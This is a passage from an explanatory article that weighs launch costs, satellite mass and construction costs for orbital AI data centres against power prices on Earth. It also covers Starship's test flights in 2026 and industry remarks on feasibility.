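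But SpaceX did not build this satellite to cool AI chips. A Starlink can spend more than a third of each orbit in shadow, so it can use only about 18 kW on average. In constant sunlight, 28 kW of new panels could power 16.6 kW of chips after Turyshev's losses, and would create 21 kW of heat. A radiator big enough for that heat would add about 200 kg, at 10 kg per kilowatt.

The modified satellite would then weigh about 780 kg, or 47 kg per kilowatt delivered to the chips. It could leave out the large antennas and most of the batteries, but it would have to carry computers and shielding. This rough estimate is close to the 49 kg per kilowatt in the table above, so the middle of Turyshev's range is a reasonable figure for a mass-produced TPU satellite.

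### Launch cost against electricity

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare the cost of launching a kilowatt with the cost of buying one on Earth. Multiplying specific mass by the launch price and dividing by the satellite's life gives a yearly cost. For the lightest satellite in Turyshev's range, at $200 per kilogram over five years, this is:

34 × 200 ÷ 5 = $1,360 per kilowatt per year

Estimates of today's launch price range from about $1,000 to $3,360 per kilogram. Turyshev cites SpaceX's price of $74 million for a Falcon 9 that can lift up to 22 tonnes, which is $3,360 per kilogram if the customer fills the rocket. The rocket would carry less to Google's higher, near-polar orbit. Forethought uses a price of about $1,500 per kilogram. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Google is taking the data center race off-planet*, cites an estimate of about $1,000 from the investment firm ARK Invest.

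| Launch price per kg | Starlink yardstick, per kW of solar output | 34 kg per kW delivered to the chips | 49 kg per kW delivered to the chips | 59 kg per kW delivered to the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,360 (Falcon 9) | $13,700 a year | $22,800 a year | $32,900 a year | $39,600 a year |
| $1,500 (Forethought, today) | $6,100 | $10,200 | $14,700 | $17,700 |
| $1,000 (ARK Invest, today) | $4,100 | $6,800 | $9,800 | $11,800 |
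| $200 (Google, mid-2030s) | $810 | $1,360 | $1,960 | $2,360 |

Google puts US data-centre power at $570 to $3,000 a year for each kilowatt that reaches the computers. That range includes electricity for cooling and other overheads, so the last three columns are the fair comparison. At $200 per kilogram, launch would cost less than the most expensive US power but at least twice as much as the cheapest. At the Falcon 9 price, it would cost 8 to 13 times as much as the most expensive power.

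At a launch price of about $300 per kilogram, launching a satellite that weighs 49 kg per kilowatt would cost as much as the most expensive power on Earth. At about $60, it would cost as much as the cheapest. Forethought's own model gives similar thresholds. It estimates that solar power in orbit would match the cost of today's off-grid power on Earth at roughly $250 per kilogram and undercut every current source there at around $50.

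### The cost of building the satellite

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues stress that their study is not a full economic analysis, since it leaves out the cost of building satellites and of the buildings and electrical equipment that a data centre on Earth needs. Turyshev estimates that those buildings and equipment cost $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, not counting the chips, which an operator has to buy whether the data centre is on Earth or in orbit.

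An orbital system weighing 40 kg per kilowatt delivered to the chips could match that only if launch and construction together cost $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. Paying for ground links and operations would leave even less for launch and construction.

Turyshev's benchmark favours the ground by omitting the electricity bill, but favours satellites by omitting the longer life of a building. If a building lasts 15 years and a satellite lasts five, a third of the building's cost plus five years of electricity comes to between $6,200 and $28,300 per kilowatt. At 49 kg per kilowatt, that allows $126 to $578 per kilogram for building and launching the satellite.

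At Google's target launch price of $200 per kilogram, matching the cost of the most expensive sites on Earth would leave $378 per kilogram for construction, or about $1.9 million for a 100 kW satellite, excluding its chips. Matching the cheapest sites would leave nothing. Orbit could therefore compete only with expensive sites, and only if a factory could build satellites very cheaply.

### What $200 a kilogram requires

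Google's main projection extends a trend in SpaceX's prices. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues find that the price per kilogram fell by about 20% each time the total mass SpaceX had launched doubled. They start from the introduction of Falcon Heavy, at about $1,800 per kilogram and 400 tonnes launched. Another 370,000 tonnes would make almost ten doublings:

1,800 × 0.8^9.85 ≈ $200 per kilogram

Starship, SpaceX's new and much larger rocket, would have to fly about 1,800 times to lift that much at 200 tonnes per flight, or 180 times a year for ten years. If 72% less mass were launched, the price would still fall to about $300.

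The result is sensitive to the learning rate, which the researchers put at 18 to 24% depending on the data they use. SpaceX would need to launch only about 100,000 tonnes to reach $200 at a 24% rate, but about 860,000 tonnes at 18%.

Launch prices also don't have to follow costs. The 9,000-plus Starlink satellites in orbit weigh at least 2,300 tonnes, so by Google's curve the price should already be below $1,000 per kilogram. Forethought's figure for today is 50% higher than that, and a dedicated Falcon 9 costs more than three times as much. SpaceX has had little competition to force its prices down, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite estimates that its margins run as high as 75%.

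The other method adds up the cost of building, refurbishing and fuelling a planned version of Starship. If SpaceX threw away every rocket after one flight, a launch would cost the company about $460 per kilogram. Using each part ten times would cut this to $60 or less, and using it 100 times to about $15. Fuel alone costs about $8 per kilogram. With ten uses and a 75% margin, customers would pay just under $250 per kilogram. On this estimate, the price depends more on how many times SpaceX can reuse each rocket than on the total mass it has launched.

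### Where Starship stands

Starship made three test flights between late July and mid-November 2026. The July flight was still suborbital (Boyle, *Lucky 13! Starship Deploys Starlink Satellites and Splashes Down Intact*, 2026). The rocket first reached orbit on 28 September. That shortened mission lasted almost two orbits, and one engine on each stage shut down early (Boyle, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*, 2026).

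On 13 November, Starship reached orbit again and released 26 Starlink satellites. Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026) reports that SpaceX had planned to catch both stages with the launch tower's mechanical arms, but the booster came down in the Gulf of Mexico. The tower caught the upper stage for the first time when it returned the next day, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026). This is progress towards reuse, since the upper stage has to survive re-entry from orbital speed, but SpaceX still has to show that it can fly the same upper stage ten times with little repair.

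The flights were about eight weeks apart, a rate of six or seven a year. Google's projection requires an average of 180 a year. According to *SpaceX wants to launch Starship more than 450 times per year* (Wall, 2026), SpaceX has permission for 25 Starship launches a year from its Texas site and has asked for 456, a request US regulators were reviewing in October. Elon Musk expects daily flights in 2027, according to *Elon Musk Sees SpaceX Achieving Daily Starship Flights In 2027* (Aviation Week, 2026).

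Even 180 flights a year, lifting 36,000 tonnes, could carry only 0.6 to 1.1 gigawatts of computing at Turyshev's specific masses, if they carried nothing else. Turyshev calculates that US data centres will add 3.4 to 9.2 gigawatts of average load a year between 2023 and 2028. Supplying the lower figure from orbit would take about 8,500 Falcon 9 launches a year, with each rocket carrying four 100 kW satellites. Tomaswick gives almost 9,000 over five years, apparently by dividing by five twice.

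### "Up to 100 times"

Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's global head of data center energy, said that data centers in space could cost up to 100 times as much as those on the ground. TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?* reported the remark on 8 November 2026, about five weeks after Google launched its prototype. At a conference in California, Corio advised the industry to "explore all the terrestrial options before we go extraterrestrial." Corio, whose job is to secure power on Earth, argued mainly that the United States has enough of it and that the real bottlenecks are permits and grid-connection studies.

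Launch costs alone cannot explain a factor of 100. The investor Jim Chanos, who bets on falling share prices, read the remark as $5 trillion per gigawatt. That implies $50 billion per gigawatt on Earth, or $50,000 per kilowatt, including chips. Launching 49 kg per kilowatt at the Falcon 9 price would add about $165,000. If the satellite otherwise cost the same as its equivalent on the ground, the total would be a little over four times the cost on Earth.

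To reach 100 times, a satellite would have to cost almost $5 million per kilowatt to build. That is conceivable for a one-off spacecraft like Google's 1 kW prototype, but hardly for thousands of identical satellites. The remark therefore seems more useful as an upper limit for present hardware than as a forecast. Beals was milder on the day of the launch, telling NPR that computing in orbit was unlikely to become cheaper than on Earth within five years.

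### The case for optimism

Forethought was more hopeful, estimating in May 2026 that orbital data centres could compete with present-day data centres on Earth within three to five years if Starship's development stayed on track. But it did not expect them to provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030.

The high price of chips is one reason for optimism, because it makes launch a smaller share of the total cost. At $200 per kilogram, launching a satellite of 49 kg per kilowatt would cost $9,800 for each kilowatt delivered to the chips, about a fifth of the $50,000 that Chanos's reading implies for a complete data centre on Earth. An operator might accept that premium to start work sooner, since connecting a new data centre to the grid can take years.

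Starting early could be worth a lot. TechRadar reports that SpaceX's chief financial officer told investors that new computing capacity pays for itself in under a year at current rental rates. If so, a year's delay costs an operator more than the data centre itself, and a system in orbit could be worth twice as much if it started a year earlier. The advantage would shrink if rental rates fell, or if operators on Earth avoided the wait for a grid connection by building their own gas turbines or solar farms. It also depends on satellite factories and rockets expanding faster than the grid. SpaceX has warned investors that its orbital data centres might never be commercially viable.

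Ariel Ekblaw, co-founder of Rendezvous Robotics, which develops self-assembling structures for space, expects slower progress. Ekblaw said at an Axios event that an AI data centre the size of a football field was unlikely within five years. According to Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality*, Ekblaw thought purpose-built installations might begin to appear within ten years. A football field is roughly the area of solar panels that Turyshev calculates is needed to generate one megawatt.

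Cheap launches would also help SpaceX more than Google. If Starship costs SpaceX $60 per kilogram to fly and customers pay $240, launching a satellite of 49 kg per kilowatt would cost SpaceX about $590 a year for each kilowatt delivered to the chips, and Google about $2,350. Competing rockets or the deal Google was negotiating in May could bring its price closer to SpaceX's cost.
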